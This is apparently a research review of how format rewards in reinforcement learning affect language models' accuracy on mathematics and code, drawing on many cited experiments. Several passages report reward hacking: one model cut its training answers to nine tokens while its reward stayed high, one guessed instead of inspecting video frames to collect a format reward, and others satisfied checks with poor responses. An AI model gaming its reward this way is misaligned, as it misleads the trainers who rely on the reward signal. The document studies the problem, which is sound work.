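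Du and colleagues also find that strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate, to within 0.025. That error is large for the untrained model, where the product is 0.025 and the real score is 0.050. The approximation assumes that wrapped answers are right as often as unwrapped ones, but before training the wrapped answers were right much more often, about 54% of the time. After training, the figure was 33%. The model had not become worse at mathematics, but training had taught it to wrap its weaker answers too. Chang and colleagues' caution about the two factors moving together applies here.

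### Reasoning improves later, and by less

Strict accuracy levelled off in the first run, which Du and colleagues attribute to a decaying learning rate rather than a limit on what the model could learn. They restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy also reached 0.408, and the tag rate reached 0.983. The strict and lenient extractors gave the same accuracy because the model now wrapped nearly every answer in tags.

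The starting tag rate in that comparison is 0.108, which looks like the untrained model's rate rather than the plateau's, so the rise in lenient accuracy probably spans all of training. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.300, wrapping answers in tags would by itself have raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to about 0.295, roughly two-thirds of the actual gain. Better mathematics accounts for the rest. On a test of about 120 answers, the lenient rise is about 13 more correct answers, which suggests an improvement but is not firm evidence of one.

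The group arithmetic only partly explains why format comes so far ahead. With 9% of answers wrapped and 28% correct, the net push toward the wrapper is only about 1.25 times the push toward correct answers. The bigger reason is presumably that format is easier to change, which another experiment by Du and colleagues supports. They found a set of features that the trained model uses for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a comparable set of format features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the untrained model recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gain in accuracy. A constant nudge can produce the format, but the arithmetic seems to depend on activity that the model has to keep up from step to step as it writes.

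Adding worked examples to the prompt gives a similar result. On GSM8K, examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, almost matching the trained model's 0.760 without them. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, examples raised it only from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614. So on the easy problems training mostly brought out ability that a good prompt could also bring out, and on the harder ones it improved accuracy beyond what the examples did. The trained model did no better with the examples than without them, and on MATH-500 it did much worse.

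The format gain also transfers more readily than the gain in mathematics. Du and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, where its strict accuracy rose 23 points and its lenient accuracy rose 5. On MATH-500, which it had not trained on, strict accuracy rose 13 points and lenient accuracy rose 3.

In one of their longer runs with a silent gate, the model's answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens (pieces of words) to 9. It had learned to write only a tagged answer, with no working, and the reward stayed high. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length. The researchers call this reward hacking limited to the training problems. A coding model would find this shortcut harder, since nine tokens of code seldom pass a good set of tests.

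### The same order in larger runs and in code

*MiMo* (2025), the technical report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same order in a run that mixed mathematics and code. The run started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the first steps of reinforcement learning, the model mainly adapted to the function that extracts the answer, for example by putting a box around a mathematical answer. There was no format reward, so the whole effect came from the gate. Xiaomi also replaced any group in which every response failed or every response passed. Early on, the remaining groups would have been those where at least one response happened to use the right format, so training on them would have strongly reinforced that format.

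If the early steps teach mostly format, teaching the format first might make them unnecessary. Xiaomi tried this with a light round of supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers. The fine-tuned model started ahead of the model without fine-tuning but fell behind it after about 500 steps. A much heavier round, on about 500,000 examples, gave the best final results on both mathematics and code. Learning the format early therefore gave only a temporary advantage, while the heavier round presumably also taught some reasoning. However, the observation about the extractor is a remark in a discussion section, and Xiaomi does not report extraction rates that would show how long the format phase lasted.

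The model trained from the base kept improving at programming between steps 2,000 and 2,500, long after any such phase, while its mathematics performance fluctuated and declined. Xiaomi attributes this to the mathematics reward, which the model had learned to exploit, and notes that tests make the code reward much harder to exploit.

For training on code alone, the clearest evidence comes from a run by Ouyang and colleagues that used ten responses per prompt. The model, DiffuCoder, is a diffusion language model that had already been through supervised training. It mastered the format but solved almost nothing. This confirms that format is learned first, but gives no support to the claim that correctness follows. On problems that hard, the model could only have learned format from the reward. Whether that was useful depends on the benchmark.

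Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on code with a reward in which passing the tests was worth 1.0 point out of 3.1. The rest went to required tags (0.5), valid syntax (0.5), non-trivial code (1.0) and a non-empty reasoning block (0.1). Reward and accuracy made most of their gains in the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and rewards within the 1.5-billion-parameter model's groups soon varied much less. This is what one would expect if the easy terms reached their maximum first, but the curves show only the total reward, not the order in which its parts rose.

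Their smallest model improved the most while seldom using the required tags, even though the tags were worth half a point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always learn format first. One possible explanation is that GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the sampled responses, and the format reward, as described, required all the tags and sections to be present. If a model gets the tags right 1% of the time, only 4% of groups of four and 8% of groups of eight contain a response that gets the reward. In the other groups, every response gets the same format reward, so that reward can't teach the model to use the tags. The length limit may also have contributed, since the model's long reasoning often ran past it, which would cut off any tag at the end. The model already used the code fence reliably, so it didn't need to learn that part of the format.

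Whether the reward can teach a format therefore depends heavily on how often the model uses it before training. Du and colleagues' model wrapped 9% of its answers at the start, enough for many groups to contain an example to reinforce. A model that starts near zero may need a worked example in the prompt, a round of supervised training or partial credit for each tag before the reward can teach it the format.

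## When does rewarding format help training, and when does it damage it?

A model can learn a format without getting better at the task, and sometimes it gets worse. One way to isolate the effect of format is to use a format-only reward, which gives 1 to every response in the required format, whether the answer is right or wrong. In mathematics, such rewards have often produced most of the gain that rewarding correct answers produces. In other experiments, a reward or penalty for format made the model worse. Much of the difference comes from how often the model follows the format before training, how much weight the reward gives to format relative to correctness, and whether wrong answers can still earn the format reward. The evidence on code is thinner and comes mainly from one comparison of diffusion models.

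### Format as the whole reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding only the presence of a boxed answer raised its score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, almost half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got an even larger share of the improvement from a format reward. Theirs checked that the answer was a valid mathematical expression, a slightly stricter requirement than putting it in a box. For about 15 training steps, which brought over 85% of the total improvement, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved as fast under this reward as under a reward for correct answers. The format-only model then stopped improving and had changed little after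 100 steps.

The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks after training on the same 17,000 problems. The last column is the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Model | Untrained | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
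| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training on mathematics | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The format reward worked best on the Qwen models and worst on Mathstral. It raised Mathstral's MATH-500 score from 51.4 to 52.0, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8. One of the three benchmarks, the AIME competition, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the averages by about a point.

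Xin and colleagues argue that the training brought out ability the model already had. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model and the format-only model each solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once. The paper's format counts also support this. In a separate test on MATH-500, the untrained model used the right format 87.3% of the time and scored 61.7%, so about 71% of its well-formatted answers were right, if badly formatted ones counted as wrong. After format-only training that figure was about 73%, so the format reward had done little to improve the mathematics itself. After correctness training it was about 78%.

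Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted responses, right or wrong, gave a score of 71.3%, slightly better than the 70.1% from the format reward. Fine-tuning on reference solutions written in advance lowered the score to 51.3%. The gain seems to have come from making the model's own better behavior more frequent, which did not require reinforcement learning.

### One training problem is enough

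If the early gain comes mostly from habits, the model should need few problems to learn them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as with 1,209 problems. Another problem, about finding a wind speed, worked nearly as well. Its reference answer is slightly wrong (12.8, where 12.7 is closer), and the untrained model could already do every step except the final cube root.

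When the reward was given for any answer the grader could parse, right or wrong, the model reached 65.4% on MATH-500 after training on the wind problem alone and 65.0% after training on the 1,209 problems. Rewarding only correct answers on the wind problem brought it to 72.8%. The format reward therefore accounts for about 29 of the 37 points gained on MATH-500, but for a smaller share on harder tests. On AIME 2024, training on the wind problem raised the score from 6.7% to 8.8% with the format reward and to 15.4% with the reward for correct answers.

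Before training, only 59.6% of the model's responses had a box, and nearly all the unboxed ones had no correct answer anywhere. Wang and colleagues checked this by having another language model, QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer in the whole response. Accuracy was 35.8% by this measure, practically the same as the 36.0% from the ordinary grader. By step 60, 97.4% of responses had a box and accuracy was about 70% by both measures.

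Here the responses with a box were better, whereas the small model that Du and colleagues studied often had the right answer in the wrong place. Perhaps a box tends to come at the end of a completed solution, so a model that learns to produce one also learns to complete its solutions, though Wang and colleagues do not test this. They did find a similar effect from twenty steps of training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward, which also gave the model no information about answers. This training raised the score to 63.4%, and they suspect that the gain also came from fixing the format.

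### Random rewards did better than format

In the experiments that made format-only gains well known, Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random. The 7B model gained 21.4 points, more than it gained from the format reward. This is the strongest reason to doubt format-only gains, because the training procedure may improve this model whatever the reward is. A gain under a format reward is therefore weak evidence that the format requirement caused it.

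Shao and colleagues blame clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before the limit applies. A token at 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restrains only downward moves. Random pushes up and down then no longer cancel, and the model drifts toward whatever it already does often. In this case, it often reasoned by writing code that it never ran. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and the habit happens to correlate with better answers.

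*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes the gain to contamination instead, saying that the model had seen the test problems during its original training. It reports that, before the reward training, the model already gave the correct MATH-500 answers a high probability and only the answer format a low one. On this account, even random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorised. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review adds a third explanation, that strong models improve under almost any training of this kind, and concludes that the question is still open. The studies also use different prompts, which can affect the results considerably. *Exploration vs Exploitation*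 (2025), which disputes the clipping account, used a prompt that asks for the answer in a box. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether the words "Solve the math problem" came first.

Xin and colleagues' results weaken two of these explanations in the case of format rewards. On three sets of problems that were probably not in the model's training data, the average score rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the correctness reward. They also turned off clipping in a run that rewarded both format and moderate response length, and the model's score still rose from 36.6% to 55.0%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. So the format gain looks more real than the random one, at least on Qwen models.

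Starting scores are another reason for caution. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several such papers, including Shao and colleagues', and official or standardised ones. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 51.0% on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 50.8% in Xin and colleagues', but 63.6% in a third study described below. That gap of about 13 points is nearly as large as the 13.8-point gain from rewarding a box, and a model that starts from a badly chosen prompt has more formatting errors to correct.

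### A penalty for a missing box

The third study, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. The standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the study also tested a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response without its answer in a box.

With the standard reward, both models improved. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, with most of the gain on the easy GSM8K problems (39.7% to 79.2%), and Qwen's average rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. Under the penalty, Llama's responses grew rapidly longer early in training, its accuracy did not improve, and the training collapsed. Qwen, which followed the format from the start, did well for a while and then lost accuracy as its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues show the penalty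 runs as curves without final scores, so the size of the damage is hard to determine.

They attribute Llama's collapse to how rarely it boxed its answers at the start, which meant the penalty punished many correct ones. The arithmetic supports this. If a model boxes 10% of its answers and gets 20% right, and the two are independent, its average reward under the penalty is −0.88. Doubling its accuracy would raise that by only 0.02, but boxing every answer would raise it by 1.08. For a model that boxes 90% of its answers and gets 60% right, 20 more percentage points of accuracy would add 0.18 and boxing every answer would add 0.16, so the two have about equal weight.

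Under the penalty, a correct answer without a box also gets a lower reward than a wrong answer with one, so the correct answer can have a negative advantage. A bonus of equal size can have the same effect.

This does not explain what happened to Qwen, which rarely triggered the penalty. Long reasoning may be more likely to end without a box, for instance by running into the length limit. If so, the safest way to avoid the −1 penalty would be to reason less, which fits the shorter responses. Zeng and colleagues do not test this, but a study of video models reports much the same behavior.

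### When guessing is the safe choice

In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model could request more frames from a chosen part of the video before answering, and each request had to follow a set format. They first included a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The model quickly stopped requesting frames and answered at once, because even a random guess in the right format earned the format reward, while each request risked a format error and a reward of zero.

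Some made-up numbers show how this depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a blind guess is right 25% of the time and never breaks the format. Looking at more frames makes the answer right 50% of the time, but a quarter of the attempts contain a format error and earn nothing. With 1 point for a correct answer and w for the format, the average rewards are

- guessing: 0.25 + w
- looking first: 0.75 × (0.5 + w) = 0.375 + 0.75w

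Looking first earns more reward than guessing only if the format reward, w, is below 0.5. At 0.1, the model would still have an incentive to look first. If the format reward equaled the accuracy reward, guessing would earn clearly more, even though it gives the right answer less often (25% against 37.5%).

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. An invalid request already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward, so the model still had a reason to get the format right. Their evidence for the harm is a curve of how often the model acted, and they don't report how much the format reward reduced accuracy. A coding model that can either submit a program immediately or test it first with a tool call faces a similar choice, so the same problem could arise, though the experiment did not involve code.

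They had similar trouble with a bonus for requesting frames. When they gave it regardless of the final answer, the model repeated the same request in a loop and its reasoning decayed into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped the collapse, but the model still made pointless requests on the way to a right answer, so they added a rule-based filter that gave such attempts zero.

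### Format without correct answers

A small 2026 experiment shows how badly a format-only reward can go. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model that was already instruction-tuned, on 100 GSM8K problems and used a test set of 50. The prompt asked the model to solve each problem step by step and put the answer in tags. The experiment compared three runs that differed only in their reward, and measured accuracy in all of them by taking the last number in each response as the answer.

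| Reward | Tag use, before | Tag use, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Correctness only, lenient extractor | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 70% correctness, 30% format | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

The format-only run reached perfect compliance and lost nearly all its accuracy. The experimenter's explanation is that once every response earns the format reward, the rewards no longer differ and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. But accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, as compliance was climbing to 0.968, so most of the loss happened while the model was learning the format. It's more likely that the model found an easy way to produce the tags, such as skipping the working, and that the reward reinforced it.

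The combined reward avoided this. Its accuracy ended almost level with the correctness-only run, and the model kept using its tags, which it nearly stopped doing when they earned no reward. The format portion also rewarded wrong answers, but its weight of 0.3, next to 0.7 for correctness, was small enough to do no visible harm in this run.

Starting compliance was fairly similar in the two models, at 44% and 60%, so it cannot explain why format-only training hurt this model and helped Wang and colleagues'. A more plausible explanation is that a mathematics model usually gives a boxed answer after a worked solution, so rewarding the box also rewards the working, whereas an instruction-trained model can wrap any number in a pair of tags. But this was one run on a tiny model, and the differences in prompt, training length and test may matter as much.

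### A faithful extractor can be a poor reward

The same experimenter asked whether the extractor that reads a model's answers most accurately also makes the best reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the final answer in each of 500 responses, of which 140 were correct. The last-number rule matched these readings most closely, missing 12 of the correct responses and wrongly crediting 5 others. A strict extractor that read only the tags missed 96 and wrongly credited 2. A lenient extractor, which could also credit a number from the middle of the working, missed only 5 but wrongly credited 57.

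Each extractor then supplied the reward for a separate training run, and the judge graded each trained model's most likely response to each of 50 problems. The untrained model scored 0.460. Training with the strict tag extractor gave 0.480, and training with the lenient one gave 0.460. The last-number rule, which was the most faithful extractor, produced the worst model, with a score of 0.320.

This result is fragile. The gap between 0.320 and 0.460 is seven problems, from a single run of each. The order changed when responses were sampled randomly and scored by the last-number rule. The lenient reward then gave 0.343, the last-number reward 0.325 and the strict reward 0.282, against 0.265 before training. The last-number reward came second even though the test used its own extractor. A safer conclusion is that an extractor that works accurately on an untrained model's responses does not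 guarantee a good reward, because training changes those responses.

### Five rewards for generated code

The closest thing to a controlled test for code comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained DiffuCoder and a second diffusion model, Dream-Coder, five times each on a set of hard programming problems, with a different reward each time. Three of the rewards were the format, syntax and Pylint rewards described earlier (the table lists Pylint as static analysis), and only code that parsed could receive the Pylint reward. The other two were a similarity reward, which compares the code's words and structure with those of a reference solution, and a test reward, which is the share of tests passed.

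The table shows the percentage scores after training.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| | Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| | Static analysis | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| | Syntax | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
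| | Static analysis | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |

Static analysis did best overall on DiffuCoder and cut the time for each round of sampling and scoring by 9.4%, because no code had to be run. The format reward beat the test reward by 11 points on HumanEval, lost by 3 on MBPP and came within a point on LiveCodeBench. On Dream-Coder, the format reward was slightly behind the test reward on the two easier benchmarks but well ahead on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 8.1 against 3.6.

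The tables do not include the models' scores before reinforcement learning, so this does not prove that format rewards improve coding. A reward that looks good may only have done less damage than the others. DiffuCoder's format reward soon levelled off near its maximum, which left little to learn from, so the format-only model may be close to the starting model. If so, the test reward made DiffuCoder worse on HumanEval. With the syntax reward, which any valid program earns, DiffuCoder scored half as high on LiveCodeBench as it did with the test reward.

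Combining format with the tests had opposite effects on the two models. The first figure in each pair is for tests alone, the second for tests plus format:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 → 48.0 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 14.9 → 8.9 |
| Dream-Coder | 69.1 → 68.5 | 61.9 → 61.6 | 3.6 → 8.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that easy rewards can dominate training. On their account, the extra terms interfere when the test reward is already informative, as with DiffuCoder, and help when it is too sparse to learn from, as with Dream-Coder. But their own training curve for DiffuCoder shows a test reward near zero throughout, which is hardly informative. And if format had dominated the combined run, that run should have scored close to the 14.0 that format alone reached on LiveCodeBench. It scored 8.9, lower than training with either reward alone.

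Chance may explain part of this, as each result comes from a single training run and all runs used the same random seed. The results also may not have been scored as described. Ouyang and colleagues say they count a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs pass, but a HumanEval score of 53.9% does not correspond to a whole number of its 164 problems. It does match 265 of the 492 sampled programs, so it may be the average pass rate across all samples.

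The ranking of the rewards also changed with the difficulty of the training problems. With medium problems, a combined reward gave the best LiveCodeBench score (16.2), and with easy problems, the similarity reward was the best single reward for HumanEval. The value of rewarding format in code therefore seems to depend on the model and the problems, but two models are too few to show how.

Xin and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on code before and after training it only on mathematics. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, it scored 52.4% before training, 51.8% after training for correct mathematical answers and 62.2% after training for their format alone. On MBPP+, the equivalent for MBPP, the score rose from 40.5% to 52.6% with the reward for correct answers and to 50.5% with the format reward. The format reward concerned mathematical answers, so it cannot have directly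 taught the model to use a code fence. The model may have learned to give cleaner, more complete responses in general, but without extraction rates for the code, we can't tell whether it wrote better programs or the extractor found more of them.

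## Does the trained format persist when a different one is requested?

A model trained to put its answer in a box may have learned to use whatever format the prompt requests, or to use a box regardless. Ordinary training rewards both rules equally, because every prompt asks for the format that the extractor reads. The two rules produce different outputs only when a prompt asks for another format, such as a raw Python file from a model whose reward has always required a code fence. The best experiment on this is in mathematics, where boxed training often made a model worse at using another format on request. For code, the evidence comes from supervised training and from tests of finished models.

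### Two formats and two requests

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K problems for 100 GRPO updates. In one version, the prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs, and the reward depended only on what followed them. In the other, the prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the reward depended only on the box's contents. They trained both versions with five random seeds and tested every trained model on the 1,319 test problems with both prompts. They also tested the starting model on the same problems to measure any loss from training.

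The table shows the percentage of responses with an answer in the requested format, whether or not the answer was right. A response that used both formats counted as following the request.

| Model | Asked for hashes | Asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.5 | 99.8 |
| Hash-trained, all five runs | 99.7 to 99.9 | 99.5 to 99.9 |
| Boxed-trained, run 1 | 60.1 | 99.8 |
| Boxed-trained, run 2 | 25.6 | 99.8 |
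| Boxed-trained, run 3 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| Boxed-trained, run 4 | 59.5 | 99.8 |
| Boxed-trained, run 5 | 21.1 | 99.8 |

In four of the five runs, boxed training cut the use of hashes on request by 35 to 74 percentage points from the starting 95.45%. In run 3, the use of hashes rose by 2.5 points. Responses without hashes nearly always had a box instead (1,038 of 1,041 in run 5), so the model was still marking its answers, but in the wrong format. On 300 of the problems, we also tried two rewordings of the request, and under both the same four models got worse and the run 3 model improved.

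Counting responses with both formats as compliant makes the boxed-trained models look better than a stricter count would. When asked for hashes, the starting model used hashes alone in 1,197 of its 1,319 responses. After boxed training, the four affected models did so in 75, 101, 367 and 48. The prompt did not forbid a box, so a response with both formats still followed it. But in code, a leftover delimiter can make a response fail, because a file that contains a correct program and a stray fence does not run.

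A persisting format can greatly lower a measured score. In run 1, the strict extractor for hashes gave the starting model 77.7% and the boxed-trained model 56.4%. Math-Verify, a grader that looks for an answer anywhere in the response, helps to show that most of the missing answers were still there. Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of grader using the interaction, which is the hash-trained model's lead over the boxed-trained model when the prompt asks for hashes, minus its lead when the prompt asks for a box. The interaction is zero if the training format doesn't affect how well a model handles each request. Across the five runs, the interaction in accuracy averaged 42.7 points under the strict extractors and −0.2 under Math-Verify.

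### A habit that the reward did not rule out

Only boxed training did this damage, and hash training left the use of boxes intact. The most likely reason is that Qwen already preferred boxes. The starting model put a box in 93 of its responses when asked for hashes, but never used hashes when asked for a box. Boxed training therefore strengthened an existing preference, while hash training had to work against it and may have kept the model responsive to the requested format. Chang and colleagues also interpret their results as depending on how familiar each format was, but they did not test whether this explains the asymmetry.

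Always using a box and using the requested format earn the same reward on every training prompt, so chance details of training can determine which rule the model learns. This would explain the variation between runs. Five runs are too few to say how often the model learns to always use a box, but it clearly isn't rare with this recipe.

A control experiment links the preference to the reward. With SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues compared a reward that required the marker with one that required only a correct answer. The interaction, measured this time by how often the model used the requested format, was 64.1 points with the marker required and −6.5 without it. This was a single run, and the starting model followed the two requests only 29% and 17% of the time, so its compliance had little room to fall.

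One remedy is to vary the requested format during training, so that a model with a fixed habit loses reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes this kind of training, also with GRPO. Each prompt combines an ordinary instruction with a constraint that a program can check, and the final test uses constraints that were not in the training set. *VerIF* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on instruction following also improved kinds of behavior absent from the training data, such as following instructions over several turns, without harming mathematics. It suggests adding such prompts to training runs for mathematics and code. These results make it plausible that mixed requests would have preserved Qwen's use of hashes, though neither shows it directly.

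### Changing only the final marker

Reinforcement learning changes many things at once because the model trains on its own responses, so Chang and colleagues ran a supervised control that varied only the answer marker. They made two copies of 7,377 worked solutions, identical byte for byte except that one gave the final answer after hashes and the other in a box. The training prompts contained only the question, with no format instruction. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on each copy, then tested both models with requests for each format on 500 problems, with four responses per problem.

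The table gives accuracy in the first of three runs.

| Training copy | Request | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Hashes | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Hashes | Box | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Box | Hashes | 0.1 | 56.2 |
| Box | Box | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The hash-trained models never produced a correct boxed answer in 6,000 responses over three runs, although they found the right answer more than half the time. The starting model had scored 55.9 points higher with the box than with the hash, so changing a few characters at the end of each solution was enough to reverse its preference. The three runs gave almost identical figures, while the reinforcement learning runs varied a great deal.

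The habit here was much stronger than in the reinforcement learning runs, probably because the training prompts never mentioned a format. The same marker followed every question, and nothing in the prompts linked it to an instruction. Both copies also lowered the model's lenient accuracy, from about 70% to about 55%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a marker becomes a habit than of what the marker itself does to ability, for which it is poor evidence.

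### The right marker with the wrong value

A model can follow the requested format without putting its actual answer in the requested place. Chang and colleagues gave their hash-trained 7B model the harder MATH-500 problems, again with both requests. In the first run, when asked for hashes, the model put something after them 99.4% of the time, up from 63.4% before training. But the share of responses with the right answer after the hashes fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.8%. When asked for a box, the same model scored 76.6%.

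In 67 of the 500 responses to the hash request, the trained model wrote the correct answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hashes. The starting model did this three times. One response worked out −50, boxed it, and reported 50 after the hashes. Another boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and reported 69.

These mistakes look like a habit from the training problems, whose answers are almost all plain whole numbers. On the 180 MATH-500 problems with other kinds of answer, such as fractions, negative numbers and expressions, 159 of the hash-trained model's responses had only digits after the hashes. The number correct fell from 87 to 13. On the 320 problems whose answer was zero or a positive whole number, it rose from 178 to 246. The model had apparently learned that digits follow the hashes, which was true throughout its training and is not part of the request. (Chang and colleagues made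 this breakdown after seeing the results, and the group of 180 is a mixture of unlike problems.)

In the other two hash-trained runs, the strict score on MATH-500 rose by 11.0 and 15.8 points while Math-Verify's score fell by 11.0 and 8.2. Even human grading did not settle whether the models had got worse overall. Still, a response can follow the format and misreport the result, and a check for the marker alone would miss the error.

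Something similar happens with other checkable instructions. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning on such instructions. The trained versions satisfied more of the constraints but gave lower-quality responses. Leading models could also get full credit for responses that did little to answer the prompt.

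### JSON and XML did not interfere

Training on one format does not always weaken another. Chang and colleagues chose JSON and XML, two common ways of structuring data as text, because a different model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, already used both reliably on request. Before training, it followed the JSON request 97.4% of the time and the XML request 98.4% of the time on the test set. The researchers then trained one version on each format, with three seeds, and tested both versions on both requests.

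The interaction in use of the requested format was 0.38, 0.30 and 0.68 points, compared with an average of 47.1 for hashes and boxes. Both versions improved slightly in every run at the format they had not trained on.

A model doesn't always keep a format it already handles well. Qwen followed the hash request 95.5% of the time before boxed training, and usually lost much of that ability afterward. Retention may depend on whether one of the two formats is the model's default. Models often box mathematical answers without being asked, while users have to request JSON and XML. The experiment can't settle this, because both the model and the formats differed between the comparisons.

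### Fences inside programs

Chang and colleagues report code results only for models trained on mathematics. The starting model already fenced its code so reliably that strict and lenient extraction differed by less than 0.05 points on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Better formatting could therefore hardly have raised the scores, but the result does not show whether the model could leave the fence out.

A clearer example of a code-formatting habit appearing in the wrong place comes from supervised training. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied how well diffusion models repair programs. They took correct solutions from four benchmarks, changed one operator, name or number in each, and kept those that then failed their tests. The model repairs the program in place, and in each round it blanks out the tokens to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 or less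 and predicts them again. The result goes to the interpreter without passing through an extractor, so any code fence in it is a syntax error.

LLaDA-8B-Base was fine-tuned on 12,000 coding documents in two ways. The standard version learned to fill in blanked-out tokens. The corrective version also learned to restore tokens that had been swapped for random ones, which was meant to help it notice mistakes. The original model put no code fence in any of its 3,184 repaired programs, but both fine-tuned versions picked up fences from the training documents. On the HumanEval+ problems, 78.7% of the standard version's programs and 94.9% of the corrective version's contained a fence after a single round.

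The other three benchmarks had far fewer fences, at most 8.9% after one round. The difference comes from whitespace, since the model added fences mainly where the surrounding text left room for them. Every HumanEval+ program body began with a blank line and ended with two line breaks, which the model was free to rewrite, and it put fences there.

Zhang and colleagues first removed the fences by cutting each program off at its first fence. This works when the fence comes at the end, but after four rounds the corrective version had also put a fence before the code in 221 of its 511 HumanEval+ programs, and cutting there left nothing to run. They then tried deleting the fence lines and keeping the code. The table shows the average percentage of programs repaired under each treatment.

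| Version | Rounds | Fences left in | Cut at first fence | Fence lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 1 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Original | 4 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 4 | 46.0 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 4 | 51.8 | 62.3 | 70.7 |

The original model ranks first at both depths when the fences are left in and last when they are removed. On HumanEval+ alone, removing the fences raised the corrective version's score after one round from about 2% to 74%. Even the second rule doesn't correct for all of the formatting damage, because it leaves behind the word "python" from the opening fence. After four rounds, 38 of the corrective version's HumanEval+ programs had a line containing only that word, and all 38 failed.

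The removal rule favors the fine-tuned models by design, since only they write fences, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the second version after finding the leading fences. Still, the rule hardly affects the original model's scores, and it seems fair to count a program as repaired when its code is right and only a fence stops it running. The larger limits are that each version comes from one training run and that no instruction told the models to leave fences out. The results are evidence that supervised training can make fences a habit, but they don't show whether the habit persists when a prompt asks for code without fences.

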